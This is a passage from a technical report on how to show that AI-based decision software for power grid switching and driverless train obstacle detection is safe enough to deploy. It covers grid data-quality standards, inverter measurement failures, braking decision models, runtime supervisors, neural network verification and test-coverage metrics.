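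A second NERC standard, TOP-010-1(i), requires each transmission operator to have a procedure with criteria for the quality of its data, a way to show that quality to the people in the control room, and steps for fixing problems. It requires the same for the quality of the operator's analysis. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) suggests checking the data for readings outside a set range, readings that haven't changed for too long, and values entered by hand. For the analysis, it suggests checking whether the calculation converged and how well it matches the measurements. The operator also needs a monitor that reports when the alarm software fails and that must not fail along with it, a safeguard FirstEnergy lacked in 2003.

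In its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016), NERC asked the federal energy regulator to approve this standard and a parallel one for reliability coordinators. It rated every requirement in both as medium risk, arguing that violations were unlikely to cause instability or cascading failures. The regulator disagreed about the data quality requirement and had its rating raised to high, according to the version history of NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. The events of 2003 support the regulator, since one wrong line status was enough to disable MISO's estimator. They equally support a high rating for the alarm monitor requirement, which is still rated medium in the coordinators' standard.

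### Who decides which data are necessary

Most of these rules let the company decide what it needs to monitor. TOP-001-6 requires a transmission operator to obtain the data from outside its area that are "identified as necessary by the Transmission Operator". The EU regulation lists what operators must monitor in their own area, including flows, voltages, frequency, reserves, generation and load. But each operator determines its own "observability area" in the local distribution networks connected to its grid. The European Commission describes this as the part the operator needs to see to determine the state of its system "accurately and efficiently". Operators must base their choice on a prescribed methodology.

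In 2008 a NERC task force recommended a stricter approach that would have made five tools mandatory, including a state estimator and contingency analysis. The team that drafted TOP-010-1 decided against it and let companies choose the tools they need. The regulator had already said that it wanted minimum capabilities, not particular products, because products become obsolete. There is a good case for this flexibility, since grids differ and a fixed list of measurements would be too long for one company and too short for another. An operator may also be unable to correct bad data from someone else.

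The weakness is that a company can't identify data as necessary if it doesn't know it needs them. In 2003, the overload on Star–South Canton surprised AEP and its coordinator because their contingency analysis had not included enough of FirstEnergy's lines. An audit might not find such a gap. The coordinators' standard grades violations mainly by how many required elements are missing from a procedure, and it sets no numerical thresholds, so a procedure that treated data as fresh for an hour could still contain every required element.

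Staff from NERC, its regional bodies and the regulator later visited nine control rooms to see how companies handle this. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) lists questions operators should be able to answer, such as how they recognise stale data and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. An experienced operator can answer these case by case and phone a neighbouring operator when in doubt, but the developer of a switching program has to answer them in advance, with numbers.

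Based on the triangle example, the developer can do that by removing each meter and each data link from the model in turn and checking that the grid remains observable. They can then add a growing error to each reading until it would change a switching decision, and check that the software detects the error before that point and identifies the faulty meter. The triangle fails this second test with three meters but can pass with four accurate ones. A maximum age for every reading would guard against frozen data. The software should also compare each line's reported status with its measured flow, because a line carrying 500 megawatts can't be open, even if the model lists it as open.

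### Devices that act on their own measurements

Some equipment reacts long before a control room could produce an estimate. An inverter, which turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, measures voltage and frequency at its own terminals and can disconnect within milliseconds. A phasor measurement unit records the size and angle of the voltage against a shared clock, so control-room software can compare angles measured hundreds of kilometres apart. Standards give figures for both devices. One cycle in the table is a sixtieth of a second.

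| Measurement | Required accuracy | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter, voltage, steady conditions | ±1% of nominal | 10 cycles |
| Inverter, voltage, during a disturbance | ±2% of nominal | 5 cycles |
| Inverter, frequency, steady conditions | 0.01 Hz | 60 cycles |
| Inverter, frequency, during a disturbance | 0.1 Hz | 5 cycles |
| Phasor unit, voltage, steady conditions | 1% total error in size and angle combined | None prescribed |
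| Phasor unit, frequency, steady conditions | 0.005 Hz | None prescribed |

The inverter figures come from IEEE 1547-2018, an American standard for equipment on local distribution networks. Installed equipment doesn't always meet them. Pure Power, a solar engineering firm, warns that some automatic switches come with sensors accurate only to ±2%. The phasor limits come from IEC/IEEE's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2018), which specifies tests under steady and changing conditions but leaves the calculation method to the manufacturer.

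A phasor error of 1% can mean an angle error of 0.57 degrees (0.01 radians), which a clock error of 26 microseconds would cause. On the triangle, this angle error shifts a calculated flow by 10 megawatts. On a shorter line with a tenth of the reactance, it shifts the flow by 100 megawatts, so an instrument that is good enough for the first line can be useless for the shorter one.

The time window matters as much as the accuracy. A short circuit can make the voltage wave jump forwards or backwards, and a device that counts cycles over a short time will mistake the jump for a change in frequency:

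apparent change in frequency = jump in degrees ÷ (360 × window in seconds)

If the wave slips back by 18 degrees on a grid running at 60 Hz, the measured frequency is 57 Hz over one cycle, 59.4 Hz over five cycles, and 59.95 Hz over 60 cycles.

### The Blue Cut fire

Solar inverters in southern California wrongly cut their output after a short circuit on 16 August 2016. A wildfire in the Cajon Pass caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines that day, and protection equipment cleared all of them normally. The worst, at 11:45, lasted two and a half cycles, or about 42 milliseconds. It didn't disconnect any solar plants, but their output fell by 1,178 megawatts.

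NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of the lost solar output to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected. The lowest frequency on the western grid was 59.867 Hz. The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle and too short to distinguish a jump in the wave from a real fall in frequency. Manufacturers confirmed the cause by playing recordings of the fault back into their inverters, and one model showed the false reading. About 450 megawatts more was lost from inverters that stop feeding in current when the voltage falls below 90% of normal. These stayed connected but took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying about 100 megawatts tripped on overcurrent, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

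The control room's measurements arrived about once every four seconds, too slowly to show all of this, so NERC could not rule out a larger loss. After the fire, the local utility and the grid operator looked for similar events and found others. The report lists eleven events between August 2016 and May 2017.

The wording of NERC's standard on frequency settings had encouraged the fast trips. The standard was meant to define when a plant must stay connected, but its table had the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz, and manufacturers took this as an instruction to disconnect at once. Certification made the problem worse. The electrical code required solar developers to install inverters certified to UL 1741, and for that certificate inverters were tested against the older IEEE 1547, which was meant for small generators on local networks, where the priority was to disconnect quickly. Developers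 of large plants were therefore installing certified inverters whose behaviour conflicted with the needs of the transmission grid. An assessor should check which kind of grid a device's certificate was written for.

To fix this, the manufacturer and the grid operator agreed to delay tripping by five seconds on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. The delay works because a jump in the wave ends within a fraction of a second, while a real power shortage lasts longer. It did not solve the problem of inverters that react to low voltage. NERC's simulations found that a single fault could expose about 7,200 megawatts of these inverters to voltages below their limit, and one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current. NERC's *April May 2018 Solar PV Disturbance Report* records that further line faults caused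 losses of solar power in October 2017 and the spring of 2018.

Later standards deal with the measurement problem more directly. IEEE 2800, published in 2022 for large inverter plants on transmission grids, requires them to stay connected through a phase jump of up to 25 degrees and to tolerate frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second, averaged over at least a tenth of a second. Over a tenth of a second, a 25-degree jump looks like a frequency change of only 0.7 Hz. The International Electrotechnical Commission has published separate specifications for the measurements that control small generators. *Distributed energy resources connection with the grid* (2023) covers frequency, and a companion part published in 2026 covers voltage.

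PRC-029-1, a binding North American standard for how inverter plants must ride through disturbances, took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, plant owners must provide simulations and control settings to show that the design will stay connected, and recordings of real disturbances to show that the plant stayed connected in practice. Many plants still have to install the recorders this requires, and owners of older plants have until January 2030 to finish installing them.

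## Showing that decisions are adequate for what the sensors report

Even when sensors meet every requirement, the software has to work with uncertain information. It may estimate from a camera image that a dark shape on the rails has a 5% chance of being a person, or estimate that a power line is at 97% of its limit, give or take 2%. It still has to decide whether to act, and actions that seem cautious, such as making an emergency stop or disconnecting a line, can also do harm. A developer therefore has to show that the decision rule sensibly weighs the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act.

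### Braking on a 5% chance

Suppose the regional train is running at 120 km/h when its cameras detect an object 1,100 metres ahead, with a 5% chance that it is a person. The train can sound its horn and continue, slow to 60 km/h and look again, or brake to a stop at once. We can compare these options by measuring harm in units, with one death counted as 10,000. The other figures are invented for illustration. An emergency stop causes 10 units of harm through falls and delays, and slowing causes 1. If the object is a person and the train continues, there is a 60% chance that the person fails to get out of the way, so the expected harm is 6,000 units. If the train slows, there is a 2% chance that the second look misses the person, which adds 120 units of expected harm.

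| Action | Harm if no person | Harm if a person | Expected harm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound the horn and continue | 0 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Slow to 60 km/h and look again | 1 | 121 | 7 |
| Brake to a stop at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Slowing is the best choice here, because it gives the cameras a closer view and still leaves the train enough room to stop.

With these figures, slowing is best when the probability that a person is there is between about one in 5,900 and 7.5%, and above that the train should stop at once. A developer who let the train brake only when a person was more likely than not to be there would have set the threshold far too high. But if the second look misses 4% of people instead of 2%, the expected loss from slowing rises to 13 units and stopping at once becomes the better choice. The developer therefore can't choose the braking rule without knowing how often whatever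 hid a person from the first look will also hide them from the second.

At 10 units of harm each, a thousand needless stops do as much harm as one death. The six-channel design that stopped needlessly every 17 hours would do that much harm in 17,000 hours. The loosest SIL 1 limit allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is about six times as long.

If the first report comes at 400 metres, too late for the train to stop, braking delays its arrival by only 1.3 seconds. The developer would have to measure how quickly people get off the track to determine whether that delay justifies an emergency stop. How to weigh a death against a thousand hard stops is instead a policy choice, which the railway should agree with the authority before testing starts.

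### A decision model with 144 states

The table covers a single braking decision, but a train's sensors report on an object many times, and each action changes what the train can do next. Engineers can model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model lists the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each sensor report in each state, and a reward or penalty for each action. The software can't observe the true state directly, so it assigns a probability to every possible state and updates these probabilities, together called the belief, after each report using Bayes' rule.

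For example, take a detector that is right nine times in ten, whether or not there is a person. If the belief in a person is 5% and the detector reports one, the belief rises to

0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

A second report raises it to 81%, but only if its errors are independent of the first, which is rarely true of successive images.

Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues (2025), in *A POMDP-based approach for obstacle avoidance in autonomous trains*, built such a model from five variables.

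| Variable | Levels, counted from 0 | Weight in the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle | Far, medium, close, critical | 3 |
| Relative speed | Moving away, stable or approaching slowly, approaching quickly | 2 |
| Obstacle type | Static object, dynamic object, another train | 2 |
| Track | Normal, slippery | 1 |
| Brakes | Normal, degraded | 2 |

The levels combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 states. The train can keep its speed, brake normally or make an emergency stop. The risk score is the weighted sum of the levels, and is low up to 7, moderate up to 11, high up to 15 and critical from 16. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement, though they note that historical data could be used instead.

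In simulation, the software estimated the risk level correctly from noisy observations in 96.3% of time steps. The average reward was about −3.19 per step, which is hard to interpret because the model gives penalties of 5, 20 and 100 points. The train could have taken a 5-point penalty in 64% of steps or a 100-point penalty in 3% of them, and the second would be far more worrying. The paper doesn't report the number of collisions.

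The model is small enough for an assessor to check by hand, which is its great advantage, and doing so reveals a problem. A person, who counts as a dynamic object, at the critical distance from a train approaching quickly on a normal track with normal brakes scores 9 + 4 + 2 = 15, which is high but not critical. In the reward function as printed, emergency braking at high risk loses 20 points and normal braking has no penalty, while at moderate risk everything except emergency braking loses 5. The printed function may simply have two lines swapped, but software optimised for it would score better by using normal rather than emergency braking for a person at the closest range.

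### Supervisors that override the learned part

Another approach leaves the decisions to a learned component but has a small conventional program check each one against a fixed rule and override it when necessary. Railways already supervise human drivers this way, with train protection that brakes if a driver goes too fast. For the regional train, the rule could be that it must always be able to stop within the distance its sensors have confirmed as clear. With 500 metres clear, the supervisor allows up to 90 km/h and brakes if the learned software drives faster. The rule is short enough that engineers can use established methods for safety software to prove the code enforces it for every input. They then have much less to prove about the learned software.

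However, the proof covers only the supervisor's decision, not the accuracy of the clear distance, which comes from the cameras and their neural networks. If they report 500 metres clear when someone is standing at 300, the train hits the person even though the supervisor works perfectly.

A grid supervisor has an advantage because it can use the laws of physics to calculate the effect of a switching action before allowing it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a safety check of this general kind, called a shield, to a learned controller. Its larger test grid is a simulation with 59 lines and 37 loads. Each test run lasts at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours at the simulator's usual five minutes per step, so revealing a rare failure would take a great many runs.

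Blocking an action is also less safe on a grid than on a railway. A stopped train can usually wait, but if the supervisor rejects every switching action that might relieve an overloaded line, the line stays overloaded until its protection disconnects it. The supervisor therefore needs an approved action of its own, such as reducing the output of a particular power station.

### Remedial action schemes

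Grid companies already let automatic equipment take drastic action, provided that engineers have set the triggers in advance. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, quotes the official definition of a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically corrects them, for example by tripping generators, cutting off demand or reconfiguring the grid. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, count 552 such schemes in North America, about half of them in the west.

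Companies want such schemes because they let the same lines carry more power. The three parallel lines from earlier can each carry 500 megawatts, but under N-1 they can carry only 1,000 in total. If a scheme cuts 300 megawatts of generation as soon as any line trips, they can carry 1,300, because the cut leaves exactly 500 on each remaining line. But if the scheme fails to act, those two lines carry 650 each, and if it acts for no reason, the grid loses 300 megawatts of generation that it needed.

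Remedial action schemes are an exception to the rule that grid control software needs no outside approval. Under PRC-012-2, set out in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the owner submits the scheme's triggers, actions and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator. The coordinator has four months to review them unless the two agree otherwise. The owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator identifies before putting the scheme into service. The main tests concern a fault in a single component.

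| Fault | What must still hold |
|---|---|
| The scheme should act, but a component fails | The grid meets the same performance requirements as for the events the scheme was designed for |
| A component malfunctions and the scheme acts needlessly | The grid stays stable without cascading failures, equipment stays within its ratings, and voltages stay within their limits |

Schemes with "limited impact" don't have to pass these two tests. The reliability coordinator decides which schemes qualify, and a scheme can qualify only if neither kind of failure could cause or contribute to cascading or instability.

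As with obstacle detectors, a second controller protects against a failure to act but adds another source of needless action. Henneberg and Erwin mention two-out-of-three voting as a guard against needless action. If each controller independently misses one event in 100, the voting scheme misses about three in 10,000, and it acts needlessly only if two controllers malfunction at the same time.

Checks continue after approval. The owner must analyse every operation or failure to operate within 120 days, and must test the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if the scheme's impact is limited. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. Texas RE (2025), the body that oversees the standards in Texas, gives 1 January 2026 as the initial date for this duty.

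The line-switching program fits this procedure poorly. It responds to whatever state the grid is in, so it is unclear whether it detects "predetermined" conditions. The single-component tests deal with broken parts, but a neural network can choose a disastrous switch even when every part works. The reviewer must also check that the logic links the right actions to the right conditions, which is feasible for a written rule but not for a neural network.

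A scheme needs a new review if its logic changes for any reason other than correcting errors, but NERC says that lowering a trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts does not require one. A vendor might want to call a change to a neural network's weights a change of settings too. But retraining can change the program's response to any grid state, so a coordinator should treat it as new logic. If each review took the full four months, the vendor could update the program at most three times a year.

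### What learned grid controllers have achieved

Researchers train most learned grid controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and is rewarded for good results. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several of these controllers on a standard test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each scenario lasts up to four weeks, or 8,064 steps, and ends early if the grid collapses. The table gives the average share of a scenario that each controller survived, at its best point in training.

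| Controller | Share survived |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, a basic learning method | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Learned adjustment of generators | 20.7% |
| Learned switching, basic version | 40.3% |
| Learned switching with hand-written rules and tuned rewards | 91.8% |
| Learning combined with a search through possible future actions | 92.8% |
| The same, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

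The best controller plans ahead by simulating sequences of switches before it chooses one. It did better with a simple reward for keeping the grid running than with a reward that combined several goals, under which it reached only 4,484 steps. Zetto and colleagues still conclude that a reliable controller needs rules from grid engineering as well as reinforcement learning.

If collapses are spread evenly over the four weeks, a survival share of 98.4% means that about 3% of scenarios end in one. That is one collapse in two and a half years of operation, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The test grid is under heavy stress and lasts only three days on average if nobody intervenes, so a real grid should do better. However, taking each controller's best point in training overstates performance.

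The controller can also keep the grid running without keeping it secure. In the standard configuration, it starts searching only when a line reaches 98% of its limit. If three parallel lines with 500-megawatt limits each carried 450 megawatts, they would be at 90% and the controller would do nothing, even though losing any one line would put 675 megawatts on each of the other two. An operator who ran the grid this way would be violating the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component.

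The controller learned fastest and most steadily when its only inputs were the line loads. Adding voltages and other data made training slower and less consistent. Line loads may be enough to suggest a switch, but checking it requires more of the measurements listed in the previous section, because the search relies on a simulator that contains the entire grid.

*RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test tasks designed with major transmission operators, lists more realistic simulators as a necessary next step towards deployment. The EU is also funding AI-EFFECT, which links test laboratories in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal and is meant to provide "risk and certification workflows" (CORDIS, *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe's energy transition*). The German laboratory will compare AI with conventional engineering methods for managing congestion, which a buyer of the switching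 program would want to see.

### Proving what a network does over a range of inputs

Formal verification proves that a neural network behaves acceptably for every input in a given range, whereas simulation tests one grid state at a time.

Suppose the three parallel lines supply two towns, which draw x₁ and x₂, in hundreds of megawatts. Each draws between 3 and 4, so the total is at least 600 megawatts. With one line open, N-1 allows only 500, so the program must never open a line anywhere in this range. A tiny network makes the decision with two neurons:

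h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 5)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = 0.5 − h₁ + 0.8 × h₂

The network opens a line if the score is above zero. The quickest check works out the range of each neuron separately. Over the permitted inputs, h₁ lies between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.3. Because this bound is above zero, the check can't rule out that the network opens a line. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 1, but h₁ equals 1 only when both towns draw 3, and then h₂ is 0.

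An exact check splits the range according to whether h₂ is active:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is 5.5 − 0.2x₁ − 1.8x₂.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the score is 5.5 − x₁ − x₂.

Both expressions fall as either town draws more, so each is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 3, where it equals −0.5. The network therefore never opens a line in this range. The proof covers every input in the range, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

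The work of verifying a neural network can double with every neuron that may be active or inactive. A hundred such neurons give up to 10³⁰ cases, and although good solvers discard most of them quickly, size remains the main obstacle. By 2020 Andreas Venzke, Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues had verified networks for test grids of up to 300 buses, while national transmission grids can have thousands. Researchers have since worked on methods for larger grids.

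The guarantee covers only the inputs in the model. If the second town's demand falls to 2 while the first draws 4, the total is still 600 megawatts, but the score is 1.1 and the network opens a line. If a factory connects to the same lines and nobody adds it to the inputs, the proof is still mathematically correct but does not cover the real flow. Detecting that the inputs have left the proven range is a separate task.

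This limit is much more severe for trains, because nobody can write "any image containing a person" as a range of pixel values the way an engineer can write "each town draws 300 to 400 megawatts" as a range of numbers. Verification can show that slightly brightening a particular picture won't change a detector's answer, which is useful but far from proving that the detector recognizes people.

### Recommending an action or taking it

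Given these gaps, most grid organisations want AI to advise operators. When NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, the discussion was mainly about supporting control room staff. The position has changed only slightly since. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas electric load, expects machine learning to give its staff recommendations in real time. It was already using machine learning for the more modest tasks of forecasting and finding anomalies in market prices. ERCOT also hopes that "AI-driven automation" will improve real-time control, but does not propose removing the operator. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (July 2026) reported that the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

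AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, has worked out the advisory approach in the most detail. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, divides the system's work into eight functions. The system determines the current situation, anticipates events, chooses how to work with the operator, communicates with them, assists them, learns from their choices, checks its advice against the rules and monitors the AI for abnormal behaviour. A regulatory officer also assesses whether decisions comply with standards.

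The framework's best idea is to show operators several options, with evidence for and against each, so they can judge the advice for themselves. GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, works this way. A busy operator given a single recommendation may accept it without thinking or reject it out of distrust.

In rail, the project focuses on traffic control rather than obstacle detection. It supported *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to reschedule trains. Rescheduling is a sensible place to start because conventional interlocking still keeps trains off conflicting routes, so a bad plan should cause delays rather than collisions. The project also funded *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), which uses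 several cooperating learned controllers for grid switching.

Keeping an operator in charge reduces the risk only if the operator checks proposals carefully. Suppose 1% of a program's proposals are unsafe. An operator who catches nine in ten of them lets through one unsafe action per 1,000 proposals. If months of good advice make the operator less attentive and they catch only half, that rate rises to five per 1,000, even though the software hasn't changed. A company that relies on the operator as a safeguard should therefore measure how many unsafe proposals operators catch, for instance by inserting some in simulator training. It should also run the N-1 check on every proposal, because that check doesn't depend on the operator's attention.

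This arrangement works only when the operator has enough time to review the decision. An operator can review a proposal to relieve an overload that will become dangerous in 15 minutes, but not an action that must follow a fault within a fraction of a second, which is why remedial action schemes act without operator approval. Driverless trains are closer to the second case. At 120 km/h, a train covers 333 metres of its available stopping distance while a remote operator studies a doubtful image for ten seconds, so it has to start slowing before the operator answers.

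## Showing that the tests cover the operating conditions

The regional train's sample ODD has ten attributes with four values each, which makes 1,048,576 combinations, far more than a railway could stage. But it has only 720 pairs of values, because the ten attributes form 45 pairs and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. It has 7,680 triples, because the attributes form 120 groups of three and each group has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

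Each test sets a value for all ten attributes, so it covers 45 pairs of values and 120 triples. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. Software testers call this combinatorial testing. It suits ordinary programs because many of their faults appear whenever two or three particular settings coincide, whatever the other settings are.

### How to calculate a coverage percentage

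Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to learned systems. The developer chooses a number k, such as 2 for pairs, and calculates

k-projection coverage = combinations of k attributes found in the data ÷ all possible combinations of k attributes

Developers can also give important values a weight, which is the number of images required. They multiply the weights for a combination, so if rain and darkness each have a weight of 3, a rainy night needs 9 images.

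In the paper's example, six images vary in three attributes, each with three values. Three images share one combination of values, two share another, and the last has a third. No value appears in more than one of these combinations. The table shows the formula applied to these images.

| What the developer counts | Coverage if every weight is 1 | Coverage if every weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 9 of 9 (100%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
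| Pairs | 9 of 27 (33%) | 18 of 108 (17%) |
| Triples | 3 of 27 (11%) | 6 of 216 (3%) |

The same six images therefore give anything from 3% to 100%, and a coverage figure means nothing without k and the weights.

The denominator of the coverage percentage also needs checking. Developers leave out impossible combinations, such as a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, and every exclusion raises the percentage. For 20 attributes with three values each, the paper mistakenly gives 10,260 triples, while its formula gives 30,780. A developer who used the smaller number could report full coverage with two thirds of the triples untested.

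Cheng and colleagues tried the method on road scenes described by six attributes. They started with five images and generated six more. Those 11 images covered every possible pair of attribute values, although the attributes allow 72 full combinations. This is efficient, but one image per pair can't show how often a detector misses a car.

### What full coverage leaves out

Tests that cover every pair can still miss the hardest case. They might include the steepest gradient at 120 km/h in clear air, level track at 120 km/h in minimum visibility, and the steepest gradient at 60 km/h in minimum visibility, but never all three extremes together. Thirty tests contain at most 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, or 47%. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists eight coverage measures, including one for how many larger combinations a test set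 happens to contain. An assessor could ask for that figure alongside the pair coverage.

Developers have to divide continuous quantities, such as visibility, into bands before they can measure coverage, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. A test at 1,900 metres then counts as covering a band from 1,000 to 2,000 metres, even though the train is much closer to its limit at 1,000. Developers should therefore test at the edges of each band as well as inside it.

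The tests needed for full coverage also depend on how the attributes are divided. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that merging two factors into one requires more tests than keeping them separate. If a railway treats rain and light as one attribute with 16 values, full pair coverage includes every combination of rain and light at every speed. If it keeps them separate, the tests can skip most of these three-way combinations and still reach 100% pair coverage.

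The measure also treats each image as a separate case. A detector may find a person in every image yet lose track of them when they pass behind a mast. Cheng and colleagues left image sequences to later work. Finally, the formula ignores anything unlisted. Deleting one of the ten attributes cuts the number of pairs from 720 to 576, which makes full coverage easier to reach but weaker as evidence.

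### Testing a small part of the ODD

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to start with a very small ODD and add to it. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried this with a simulated shunting locomotive at the Munich North yard. They call each small part a micro-ODD.

They chose the simplest useful task, moving from one track to another and stopping there, without coupling to wagons. The weather was clear and the time was between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They then divided the route wherever something new appeared, such as a signal or another set of points, which gave four scenarios. They used plain cubes in place of people, animals and fallen branches, because the locomotive's software only checks whether its lidar finds something in the way and doesn't try to identify it.

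To find the limit of safe operation, they enlarged the cube in half-metre steps, from no cube to one three metres wide, roughly the size of a freight wagon. In each run, the locomotive had to stop before an obstacle on its own track and pass one on a neighbouring track. They tested eight variants of the scenarios at each of the seven sizes, for a total of 56 runs.

The software reliably detected cubes smaller than two metres when they stood on its track. At about two metres detection began to flicker, and with its default settings the software failed to group the lidar points from larger cubes into an object. A tester who assumed that big obstacles are easier to detect, and so tried only the smallest one required, would have missed this. The limit of reliable detection lies between 1.5 and 2 metres, and three more runs, each halving that range, would locate it to within about 6 centimetres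 if the result didn't vary from run to run.

The runs exposed other faults. The digital map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so the software misjudged the locomotive's path on curves and stopped the locomotive for cubes beside the track. When the track was clear, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

Schäfer and Cichon don't say how many tests the cubes saved. Using 20 named objects instead of six sizes of cube would have raised the number of runs for the eight variants from 56 to 168. But the saving is real only if a cube can stand in for the 20 objects. This is plausible for a program that counts lidar points, though a person lying between the rails has a very different shape from a cube. It isn't plausible at all for a camera network trained on pictures of people. The saving also shrinks as the ODD grows, since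 repeating the 56 runs for every combination of four kinds of weather and four kinds of light would take 896 runs.

Everything in the experiment was simulated, including the yard, the sensors and the locomotive's motion. The missing stop function and the coarse map are software faults, so they would appear on a real locomotive too. The successful runs are weaker evidence, because a simulated lidar may return cleaner points than a real one in drizzle. Someone would have to repeat a sample of those runs in the real yard, especially the ones close to the two-metre limit.

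### What the rail datasets contain

A neural network that processes camera images needs real pictures, and railways have few of them. For *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) recorded amateur actors at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany. The dataset has 12,205 images with 33,556 marked people. It includes scenes that few other sources show, with children, people with walking difficulties, someone lying on the track and someone in a kangaroo costume.

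However, the images come from 61 video sequences, all filmed at one site on one day in April, and none at night. For the actors' safety, the train always moved away from them, so no sequence shows a person as an approaching train would see them. The single camera has a wide view of 85.7 degrees, so a person at the regional train's stopping distance of 860 metres would be about half a pixel wide. The dataset can help test detection of unusual postures at close range, but it can't support a claim about the regional train at full speed.

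Large totals can hide similar gaps. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues, 2026) describes more than seven million annotations from only 88 minutes of recordings from trains in Hamburg and Berlin. About 1.45 million of them mark a person, and 225 mark a wheelchair. Each object is marked again in every frame and in the data from several sensors. A chart of gaps would therefore show wheelchair users as covered even if all 225 annotations came from one wheelchair in view for a few seconds.

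For *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) picked 2,500 images by hand from many recordings, favoring variety over volume. The best detector they tested scored 71.2 out of 100 for detecting people, on a measure that combines missed people with false alarms. The score suggests that a detector fine-tuned on the public data is still far from what a driverless train needs, but it can't be used in the hazard formula because it isn't a miss rate.

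Deutsche Bahn and its partners in Europe's Rail want to solve the shortage with a shared "data factory". In *Requirements and specifications for Data Factory*, Neumaier, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) argue that a single railway company may never collect enough sensor data for driverless operation. In their design, trains record data and send it by radio through trackside stations to a data centre, where members can label the data, train and evaluate models, and simulate further scenes. The prototype can store 5 petabytes, enough for about 2,200 hours of uncompressed video from one of the high-resolution cameras described earlier.

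The filter at the trackside stations deserves assessors' attention. To save capacity, the stations forward only data "of high quality and importance". If the filter treats murky pictures as poor quality, it will discard the images of fog and spray that a test set most needs.

### Evidence from synthetic images

Developers cannot put children in front of trains to test obstacle detection, so they use artificial obstacles. *SynRailObs* (2025) uses image generators to add them to photographs of railways. It reports visible errors in shadows, lighting and scale. It also reports finding few background pictures of rainstorms or poor light, so the synthetic dataset has few images of some conditions that are also scarce in real datasets.

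In *OSDaR-AR*, Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) instead insert virtual objects into real video and correct the lidar data to match. They could use only three sequences from a public German dataset, because in the others the train hardly moves and the recording lasts ten frames. They made 18 sequences from these three, with 1,800 frames in total. Even with their improved positioning, a test marker was on average 19 to 77 pixels from its correct place, depending on the sequence and camera. That error may be tolerable for a boulder near the train, but a person at 860 metres is only about six pixels wide even in a long-range camera.

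A detector can pass a synthetic test by learning to react to flaws in the images, such as a missing shadow or an unnaturally sharp outline, instead of to people. Tagiew and colleagues left their actors' faces unblurred to avoid a similar problem, since a network could otherwise learn to find blurred patches.

Developers can measure how much simulated results differ from real ones by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the results scene by scene. If a detector misses 40 people in 1,000 real scenes but only 10 in their synthetic copies, the synthetic tests understate its miss rate by a factor of four. That factor applies only to conditions for which developers have real scenes to compare, so good agreement in dry weather is little evidence that tests in simulated snow are accurate.

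### Choosing which grid failures to study

The list of failures to test on a power grid is known but enormous. A grid with 10,000 elements can lose any one of them in 10,000 ways and any two in 49,995,000 ways. If each simulation takes a hundredth of a second, the single losses take 100 seconds and the pairs take almost six days. By then demand has changed many times, and every new state of the grid needs its own calculation.

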